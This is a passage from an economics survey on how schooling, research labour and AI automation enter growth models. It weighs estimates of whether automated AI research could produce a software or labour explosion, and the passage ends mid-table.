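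In Jones's account, rising schooling temporarily pushes growth above its sustainable rate. Grossman and colleagues instead treat rising schooling as part of balanced growth, because people choose how long to study and respond to the falling price of capital. That removes one of the coincidences in Jones's account, but balanced growth still requires the effect of schooling on the demand for capital to match the effect of cheaper capital exactly. Grossman and colleagues prove that no substantially looser assumption would work, and they acknowledge that theirs is a knife-edge condition, like those in other models of balanced growth.

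Their result is also a problem for the accounts above, which combine the number of workers and their skill into a single quantity, h × L. Grossman and colleagues prove that if such a quantity exists, rising schooling cannot restore the balance, however fast it rises. To restore it, schooling must change how workers use capital, not just make one worker equivalent to several. If they are right, cheaper capital caused part of the rise in schooling, and more schooling made the cheaper capital useful, so a share of growth assigned to schooling alone is harder to interpret.

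The model fits the recent record imperfectly. Schooling slowed markedly for Americans born after about 1950, although equipment kept getting cheaper while they studied and worked. The pay advantage of a four-year degree also widened in the 1980s and 1990s, which suggests that the supply of graduates was not keeping up with demand. In the model, more people would have gone to college until the advantage stopped growing. However, a version with more realistic lifetimes predicts that capital's share rises when capital improves more slowly, and both have happened since 2000.

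In the simplest version, schooling can also rise forever only because working time shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people spent three-quarters of their lives working and this share fell by 0.5% a year, it would be 45% after a century and 17% after three centuries (own arithmetic). It is hard to imagine a society in which people study for five-sixths of their lives, though it is mathematically possible.

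### Doubts about cause

The accounts assume that schooling causes the higher pay of people who have more of it, but some of them might have earned more anyway, because they were abler or had richer parents. Denison guessed that schooling caused three-fifths of the difference in pay. Applying that fraction to the 2002 account would reduce the return on a year of school from 7% to 4.2% and schooling's share of growth from 32% to 19% (own arithmetic). Denison's reduction was probably too large, because later studies of twins, and of people who stayed in school longer because the law changed, have generally found returns about as large as those from a simple comparison of wages. These studies don't rule out that employers value a degree partly as a sign of ability, in which case an extra year of school could raise one person's pay without raising national output as much.

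Countries with more schooling in 1960 grew faster over the following decades. In *Does Schooling Cause Growth?* (2000), Mark Bils and Peter Klenow used the returns to schooling seen in wages to calculate that the effect of schooling on growth could explain less than a third of this pattern. The rest might arise because people stay in school longer when they expect the economy to grow, or because good institutions encourage both schooling and growth.

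This is a serious objection to estimates that compare countries. American growth accounts avoid that comparison because they estimate the return to schooling from wages, but the objection still affects how to interpret them. If faster technical progress led Americans to study for longer, as in the models of Nelson and Phelps and of Grossman and colleagues, the half a point of growth credited to schooling was partly a consequence of that progress.

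Other cross-country studies found that countries whose schooling rose most did not grow noticeably faster, which seemed to show that schooling hardly mattered. Alan Krueger and Mikael Lindahl argued in *Education for Growth* (2001) that errors in the data could explain this result. Average schooling changes slowly, so a small error in measuring it at the start or end of a decade can be as large as the change itself. If true changes typically differ between countries by half a year and each measurement is typically wrong by half a year, the estimated effect will be a third of the real one (own arithmetic). After correcting for such errors, they found an effect at least as large as the returns to schooling in wages. This supports the accounts, though such a large correction leaves the estimate imprecise.

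### Doubts about measurement

Counting a graduate as 1.5 school-leavers treats the two as perfect substitutes. Benjamin Jones dropped this assumption in *The Human Capital Stock* (2014), a study of income differences between countries. If workers with different skills are imperfect substitutes, graduates' pay depends on their scarcity as well as their productivity, so in a country with many graduates the pay gap can be modest even when the productivity gap is large.

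As a simplified example, suppose the ratio of graduates to other workers quadruples and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2. The larger supply alone would halve graduates' relative pay. If their relative pay stays the same, each graduate must have become four times as productive relative to other workers (own arithmetic). Standard accounting would miss this improvement because it records only the change in numbers.

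Francesco Caselli and Antonio Ciccone replied that this method attributes the whole improvement to graduates' skill, when part or all of it may come from technology that suits educated workers. A graduate with a computer is more productive than one without, even if both know the same things. Both explanations fit the same wages. For research, the question is whether researchers became more skilled (h) or better technology made them more productive (A). If Benjamin Jones is right, schooling contributed more than the accounts suggest, and most of the additional contribution came from the most educated workers, who include nearly all researchers.

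Years of schooling are also a poor measure of what people know. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann have found in a series of studies that countries' scores on international mathematics and science tests predict their growth much better than years of schooling do. This doesn't prove that higher scores cause growth, since there are few countries to compare and those with good schools may have other advantages. But it does show that the value of a year of school varies, while the accounts assume that it stayed the same in the United States for decades. The available American scores give little reason to think it rose much, since seventeen-year-olds did about as well in reading and mathematics in 2012 as in the early 1970s. More weak students were staying in school until that age, though, which could hide some improvement.

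Finally, Jones suggests in the 2021 survey that people may have moved from learning on the job to learning at school, so that the total share of time spent acquiring skill has not risen since 1900. If so, the accounts would overstate the growth of skill. The argument that learning has diminishing returns would also be weaker, because it depends on study time having risen while growth stayed steady. Nobody has a long record of training at work that could settle this.

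### The levelling-off of attainment

Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school, and those born in the 1970s almost fourteen. The increase then stopped, according to the cohort data that Jones uses. He reports that about 85% of young people finish high school and a third earn a four-year degree, and that both shares have been flat since the 1990s.

Other figures show some continued growth in schooling. Jorgenson and colleagues find that the education of workers aged 25 to 34 hardly rose between 1973 and 1995, but then picked up and was still rising in 2014. Job losses among less educated workers explain only part of this rise. Federal education statistics, which also count people without jobs, show that the share of Americans aged 25 to 29 with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 29% in 2000 to 39% in 2020.

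That rise adds little to average years of schooling. If each additional graduate gained a full four years of education, ten more graduates per hundred people would raise the average by 0.4 years over two decades. The true gain is smaller, because many of them would have had some college anyway. Even the full 0.4 years would be only 0.2 years per decade, less than a quarter of the earlier pace of nearly a year per decade, and would add at most about 0.14% a year to skill (own arithmetic).

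The average for the whole workforce lags behind these figures and keeps rising as older, less educated people retire. This effect is running out too, because the generation born around 1950, whose schooling was already close to today's level, reached 65 in about 2015. Jorgenson and colleagues therefore projected that labour quality would grow much more slowly between 2014 and 2024 than it had since 1990.

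Growth in the number of researchers, the other large temporary source of economic growth, has also slowed. In the United States, it fell from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% a year between 2003 and 2018. Across the wealthy countries of the OECD, it fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, although it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years produced new ideas rather than catching up with existing ones.

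Jones thinks that finding more of the world's talent could replace rising schooling as a source of growth. Fewer than 3% of American inventors were women in 1976, and the share was still below 12% in 2016. China and India each have at least about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, and most of those people have had little chance to do research. With a λ/β of one-third, eventually having three times as many researchers worldwide would make incomes 44% higher, and having seven times as many would make them 91% higher. These calculations assume that new researchers are as good as existing ones. If barriers have kept out people who are more able than some current researchers, average quality would rise as well, without anyone spending longer in school, but this would again raise only the level of income and not its long-run growth rate.

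## When research labour can be copied: models of automated research since 2017

It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a researcher, and the number of people who can be trained is limited. An AI system that can do research is software, so anyone with enough computers can run a thousand copies of it as soon as it exists. Since 2017, economists have been working out what growth models predict in that case. Most have kept Charles Jones's research equation and changed where the researchers come from.

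### Machines that do part of the research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation. In their model, making goods and finding ideas both take many tasks. Machines do some of these tasks and people do the rest. The model takes the pace of automation as given.

How much this helps depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures this. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. In Charles Jones's example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

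A σ of 0.5 describes a project whose stages follow one another, each with its own staff. Suppose machines start to do half of the stages instantly. That removes half of the time, and the staff from those stages can join the others, which halves the time that is left. The project now goes four times as fast. In general, if L researchers do a share q of the tasks and machines do the rest, research can't exceed

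L / q^(1/(1−σ))

however good the machines are. With σ at 0.5, unlimited machines on 90% of the tasks make research 100 times as productive, and on 99% of the tasks 10,000 times (own arithmetic). These are huge gains, but they are level effects. Once machines stop taking over new tasks, the limit stops rising.

If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the limit rises at a constant rate. With a fraction of 2% and σ = 0.5, that rate is 4% a year (own arithmetic). A long series of better instruments and computers could therefore have automated more and more of research without accelerating growth.

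Output in the model can explode if machines take over every task in both factories and laboratories. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, so machines make more machines, and better ideas speed this up. Machines take the role that skill had in the joint condition for schooling and research, with ζ = 1 and with ideas helping "learning". A blow-up then follows however quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3, output would become infinite after 100 years in an economy where ideas initially grow by 1% a year and the stock of machines by 4%. If machines did all the research but people still earned two-thirds of the income from making goods, a blow-up would require β to be below 1.5, about half of its estimated value for the American economy (own arithmetic). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI in research and development, similarly summarises the 2017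 paper as concluding that an explosion is possible in principle, but that the sectors that are hardest to improve keep growth bounded.

### The software loop

Research on AI software needs no factories to produce more researchers. If a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers and someone finds a way to run each of them with half the computing power, it can run 2,000. Write C for computing power and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of researchers that a unit of computing power can supply. Research labour is then C × A. Ord substitutes this into the idea production function:

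dA/dt = c · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = c · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power is constant, this is the power law from the opening section with p = 1 + λ − β. It blows up if λ is greater than β, which means the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If it is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time.

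For example, suppose efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year and λ is 1. With a returns ratio of 1.25, the first doubling takes about eight months, the tenth takes ten weeks, and efficiency becomes infinite after five and a half years. With a ratio of 0.8, the first doubling takes ten months and the tenth takes almost four years (own arithmetic). Li and colleagues illustrate the loop with Chan and colleagues' central estimates (1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β). If efficiency initially doubles about every four and a half months, the equation makes it infinite after about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 is unusual because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of new ideas. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, the loop would be almost exactly at the threshold.

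In this loop, more efficient software adds researchers directly, whereas better ideas have only ever added human researchers slowly, through population and education. The equation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research as well as people can, and that each improvement is put to use at once. Ord shows that a blow-up also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero. He notes that the idea is older than the recent economics papers, since Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999 used the same substitution to model AI labour that speeds up Moore's law.

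### Estimates of the returns ratio

The returns ratio is about 1/3 for the American economy as a whole, which is far too low for such a loop to explode, and about 5 for computer chips. The ratio for AI software could lie anywhere between the two, and several groups have tried to measure it.

These estimates, like those for chips, compare growth in efficiency with growth in research input, so the ratio is 1 if both triple over the same period. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the published results. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives only a range. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the ratio from computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used computer chess in 2024, and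 Ho and Parker Whitfill used language models and computer vision in 2025.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | efficiency doubling times, by field | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
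| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimate for language models is the highest and the most relevant to today's AI systems. The estimate for chess, a much older field, is the only central value below 1.

Davidson also wrote a 2026 paper with Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, cited as "Davidson et al. (2026)". Unlike the two 2025 reports, it treats AI as one sector in a network where research in each sector can make research in the others more productive. Growth can then become explosive even if no sector's own feedback loop is strong enough, because each sector's gains return to it through the others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*,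 which appears to describe the same model, growth can become infinite even with bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

### More researchers or better ones

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpasses any human intellect can design a better machine than itself. In the software loop, however, the machines only get cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but they never get better at research. Ord therefore calls the loop a model of an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", and says that economists have yet to model an explosion of intelligence.

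He regards the loop as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. This is reasonable as a comparison between two uses of the same research labour, but actual progress could still be slower than the loop forecasts, because the loop also leaves out obstacles that could slow either kind of progress.

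The loop ignores quality because it measures research in interchangeable units, as Lucas measured skill. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that AI research can't work this way. If skill units were interchangeable, he argues, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a strong one.

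Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks it can't. A better AI system can do more of the tasks, which he calls capability. It may also get more done per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, which is efficiency. Efficiency can't replace capability, because no number of copies can perform a task the system can't do.

The problem of the students and Radford partly remains, because quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a task. An AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a fraction of the cost. Tadepalli accepts this and argues that interchangeability is more plausible for a single task than for research as a whole. It is also more plausible for some tasks, such as cleaning data, than for others, such as choosing what to study.

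### Two conditions for an explosion

In Tadepalli's model, the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power are fixed, and A is the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. Two limits hold research back:

- Total research can't exceed the combined labour of the humans and the AI copies. When AI labour is abundant, this limit rises by η% for each 1% rise in A.
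- Research can't exceed L / q^(1/(1−σ)), the limit given earlier, where q is now the human-only share. This limit rises by μ/(1−σ)% for each 1% rise in A.

In the long run, research grows only as fast as the slower of the two limits. The growth rate of A is proportional to research^λ / A^β, so it keeps rising only if λ times the slower of these percentages is greater than β. An explosion therefore requires both

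λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

With η = 1, the first is the condition for the software loop. The second has the same form as the joint condition for schooling and research.

If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, AI needs very little computing power for its own tasks, but the tasks only humans can do hold up the research. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI can do nearly every task, but computing power limits how much work it does. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 900 more. However many tasks the AI learns, the laboratory can never do more research than 1,000 researchers would (own arithmetic), because the same computing power is just spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the supply of AI researchers.

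In this model, the human-only share of research shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. An explosion can still happen if the share shrinks fast enough, so the full automation that Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised is not strictly necessary.

### Measuring efficiency and capability

Tadepalli estimates the two returns ratios by dividing the growth of each margin by the growth of research input, which he measures by the number of staff at AI companies. That number has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. He pools four measures of efficiency, which differ greatly. The last column of the table shows the returns ratio that each measure would give by itself (calculated here from his figures).

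| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied returns ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
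| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last measure comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain over eleven years, of which a factor of 2,700 came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of 2.6 from the rest. If most innovations have been useful because companies kept building larger models, past efficiency gains are a poor guide to what research could achieve in an explosion with fixed computing power. The first measure is the most relevant to the theory, since the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers there are, but it is based on a few models over less than two years.

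Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. From the human completion times of METR's 96 tasks, Tadepalli infers how work is spread between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to humans. He attributes 46% of the progress to better software and the rest to more computing power, and counts only the software part.

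This method assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, and that the pattern in METR's tasks extends to much longer ones. A project that takes a person six months may be hard because nobody knows whether it is worth doing, and timed tasks provide little evidence about that kind of difficulty.

| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
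| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli calculated the intervals and percentages from 200,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs for each at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. The median capability ratio in the simulations is 2.01, below his baseline result, because his baseline inputs are more favourable to capability than the middle of those ranges.

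An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges reflect what researchers have published rather than how likely each value is. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, including the 37% in which efficiency alone prevents an explosion. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. At the baseline, reducing the efficiency ratio by just 6% would prevent an explosion.

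Tadepalli leaves out several things that could change the answer in either direction. The model includes computing power only for running AI researchers, although they would also need it to train new models and run experiments. An AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue counts only as more efficient at that task, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The model also isn't suited to a world in which AI does all the research. Staff growth is measured mostly since late 2022, while the cost of running AI is measured from April 2024 to November 2025.

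### Computing power for experiments

An AI researcher with a new idea for training models usually has to test it. If a company has millions of AI researchers but only enough computing power for ten large experiments, most of them may have little to do. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) worked out that the effect of this limit on the software loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour in research.

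| Elasticity between computing power and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | λ > β |
| exactly 1 | λ × labour's weight in research > β |
| below 1 | β < 0 |

If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps through more careful experiments, and the ordinary condition applies. If it is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research output beyond a certain limit, and only a negative β would produce an explosion. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as they accumulate, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

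Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. The elasticity is above 1 if companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of computing power by using more than 1% more of it per employee. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that labour substitutes for computing power easily.

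But the experiments that matter may be those close to the size of the best current models, which have been growing. Computing power got cheaper per unit, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of units of computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

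Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the result could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs changed the result, which should not have happened if that version of the model were correct. The study therefore shows how much depends on the elasticity but does not establish its value.

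Computing power also affects the returns ratios in the previous tables. If it helps to produce ideas, research input has grown faster than staff numbers. Suppose staff and computing power have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that computing power for research grew fourfold a year while staff grew 2.4-fold. Total research input then grew about threefold a year, and efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year implies a returns ratio of 0.82 instead of 1.07. AI supplies only the labour half of the input, so the figure to compare with the threshold is 0.41 (own arithmetic).

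Better researchers might get around this obstacle. If a team can use an experiment a thousandth of the full size to predict how a method will perform in a large model, it can run a thousand times as many informative experiments with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as constant and point out that a constant does not affect the conditions. If this ability improved with each generation of AI, the number of useful experiments could keep rising even with fixed computing power. Adding researchers does not have this effect in the model. But nobody seems to have measured how quickly the ability might improve.

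### Weak links in the whole economy

A more general reply to arguments about bottlenecks is that they are vague. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate, argues that critics often point to a scarce input without calculating how much growth it would still allow. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti made that calculation for the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

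Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, if machines became infinitely productive at a third of the economy, roughly all the work that people do with their heads, total output would rise by only about 18%, because the other two-thirds would be no more productive than before. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple. Jones and Tonetti support a low value with evidence from computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

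To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

Productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year over that period. Jones and Tonetti divide this growth into two parts. The first combines people's improvement at the tasks they still do with all other sources of growth, and is at most −0.1% a year. The second is how much faster machines improved than people, multiplied by capital's 35% share of income. For the two parts to total 1.2%, machines must have improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The gap was at least 3 points in each of the six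 sectors they studied, and 9.5 points in the computer industry.

The low figure for people doesn't contradict the earlier accounts of schooling, because the official productivity data already exclude the contribution of education. Jones and Tonetti imagine a graduate from 1950 and one from today inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer, and doubt that today's graduate would do much better. If they are right, most of the apparent improvement in workers, and perhaps in researchers, came from longer schooling and better machines.

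However, the estimated size of the machines' lead is sensitive to measurement error. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The minimum lead also fell between drafts, from 5 points in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version to 3 by March.

### Simulated dates

Jones and Tonetti then let better ideas speed up automation and automation speed up the search for ideas. In the March version, they run the model forward twice, once assuming that all machines keep improving at the rate seen in private business and once assuming that they all improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

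| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Strength of the feedback (above 1 explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | not in the next 75 years | around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first simulation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its initial rate. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task or people will always have to do 3% of them. After that the outcomes diverge, and if some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

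They calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying the returns ratio, which they set at 1/3, by the effect of ideas on the productivity of machines and people. For private business, the result is so close to 1 that a small error could determine whether it crosses the threshold for an explosion. By their approximate formula, automating 1.8% of the remaining tasks a year instead of 1.7% would push it above the threshold (own arithmetic). The explosion would still be very slow.

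### Replies to the weak-link argument

Responding to the January version, Dominic Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in this model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in the same fixed proportions, although companies have good reason to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. All ideas belong to a single stock, so AI research can't speed up AI research in particular. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a separate input that companies can build up through investment, which would relieve the shortage of slowly improving human labour. He admits that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

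His point about the single stock of ideas is the most serious for researcher quality. The software loop runs inside one industry, and a model that blends that industry into the whole economy won't show the loop until it has changed a large share of production. Digital workers would help less than they seem to. If they can't do the tasks that hold the economy back, adding more of them achieves little. If they can, the model already allows for machines that take over those tasks. In both cases, what matters is how soon this happens.

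Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the model, makes the disagreement explicit. Its author thinks the elasticity will stop mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, and expects robots to match a typical person at general work around the end of this decade. Growth would then reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of the version under discussion. Other bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain. This is one person's forecast, and its weakest assumption is that progress on physical tasks will follow progress on cognitive ones. But the author is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, reflect little of recent AI.

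The elasticity matters less than the speed of automation. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 instead of his own 0.61, Tadepalli's capability ratio would have been 1.9 rather than 3.45. Even at zero, where no task can make up for any other, it would have been 1.35, still high enough for an explosion. The two models differ far more in how quickly machines take over human work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks in the economy each year, while in Tadepalli's baseline, software progress alone removes about 69% of the remaining human work in AI research each year. The work that only people can do halves in 41 years at the first rate and in about seven months at the second (own arithmetic). Part of the gap is real, since AI research happens mostly on computers and much of the economy doesn't. The rest reflects two untested measurements, one from a chatbot's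 estimates of industrial history and the other from the lengths of 96 tasks.

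## Which assumptions of the human-capital models AI changes

Several features of human life kept growth steady in the models of skill and research. People can study for only part of a finite life, each child has to learn from the beginning, and a generation takes about 30 years. The table shows what each feature did in the models and whether it still holds when the researcher is an AI system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collected several of the measurements in the last column.

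| Assumption about people | Effect in the human models | With AI researchers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifetime caps study time | Set a maximum growth rate for skill, or made longer schooling a one-time gain | No cap except cost | Computing power for training has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 |
| Each newcomer has to learn from the start | Lasting growth needed children to start in exact proportion to their elders' skill | Removed for copies, but not for newly designed models | A copy starts with all of the original's skill |
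| Skill can't be copied | Training a researcher improved only that person | Removed, as far as computing power allows | A developer can run many copies of one model |
| Ideas don't change the number of researchers within a generation | Kept effective research growing slowly | Removed | Running a model at a fixed standard gets about 3 times cheaper each year |
| Ideas barely raise the speed of learning | Kept skill and ideas from accelerating each other | Removed | Matching the 2019 model GPT-2 took 700 times less training by 2026 |
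| A generation takes decades | Made each round of improvement slow | Shortened to months, perhaps less | Release dates of new models |

### Training in place of schooling

Training an AI system has no equivalent of the cap on study time, because its developer can always pay for more machines. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the computing power used for training doubles about every five and a half months. American schooling took about 90 years to double (own arithmetic).

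Cost sets a limit instead. At unchanged prices, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.8 trillion after five more years of 4.5-fold growth a year (own arithmetic). Cheaper chips delay this limit, but spending on training can't grow faster than the economy forever, just as time spent studying can't exceed the working day.

The benefits of larger training runs also resemble those of longer schooling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Each doubling of training compute has raised the score by about 4.5 points (own arithmetic, from the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use). These gains would stop if developers stopped increasing training compute. Larger training runs therefore produce a series of level effects, which follow one another within months rather than decades.

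### Copying and retraining

A copy of an AI model starts at exactly the original's skill level, whereas newcomers in Lucas's model start at a fraction of the level that existing workers have reached. The original keeps working after it is copied, and neither retires.

Copying also changes the cost of skill. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model that can do a researcher's work. Training costs $100,000 per copy if the developer runs 10,000 copies and $1,000 per copy if it runs a million, whereas training a hundred times as many people costs about a hundred times as much (own arithmetic). Lucas stressed that acquiring human capital is a "social activity", which depends on families and other groups in a way that building factories does not. A company can buy AI skill much as it buys a factory, and because it owns the model, it can keep more of the return than an employer who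 trains staff.

Copying a model adds researchers but doesn't make them better. Improving them usually requires training a new model, and a new design starts without the old model's skill, much as a child starts without its parents' skill. But the developer pays for this training once per model, not once per researcher. Ord also lists some improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, including adjustments to an existing model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and changes to the software that runs around it.

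### Ideas that add researchers and train them faster

Lucas took population growth as given and called this a "serious omission". Each year, better software roughly triples the number of AI researchers that the same machines can run, based on the running costs Tadepalli uses. A human workforce that grows by 1% a year takes 110 years to triple (own arithmetic).

Better ideas also shorten training. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2026 improved algorithms had cut the training needed to match it by a factor of 700. No improvement in teaching has shortened human schooling by anything close to that much. The human-capital models with linear learning had to leave out the effect of better ideas on training to keep growth steady, but a model of AI research has to include it, because much of that research is finding better ways to train AI.

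AI training isn't linear in the way those models assumed, so the effect doesn't guarantee an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how much the better-trained systems improve research and how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### What AI leaves in place

Ideas get used up no matter who finds them. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Other improvements have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that software running at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve at most twofold.

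Partial help from AI runs into the same problem. Suppose two processes each account for half of a model's computing costs, and AI researchers make one of them almost free. The total falls by nearly half and then stops falling (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up further progress for a while and then stalls.

Duplication also remains and may get worse. A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, so they might try the same thing more often than a thousand different people would. But they might also coordinate better. The data can't yet show which effect is larger, because they don't reveal λ by itself.

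Experiments still take time and machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. AI researchers also need computing power to run, so they compete for it with their own experiments. The world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

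Better software may also be of little use without larger machines, since much past progress came from methods that pay off only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing until the developer gets more machines (own figures). They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have larger machines, in which case they might find other methods if computing power stopped growing.

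### Shorter rounds of improvement

If human skill grows 0.9% a year, as Lucas estimated, and generations are 30 years apart, each generation is 1.31 times as skilled as the last. If AI systems improved by the same factor every six months, they would improve by 72% a year. After ten years, or 20 rounds, they would be about 220 times as skilled, a gain that would take people 600 years (own arithmetic). This growth is very fast but steady, and it would accelerate only if the rounds got shorter or the gain per round got larger.

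The table compares these possibilities. Each row starts with a 31% gain in a six-month round, and the figures show the factor by which skill would grow in a year of rounds like the current one (own arithmetic).

| Later rounds | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
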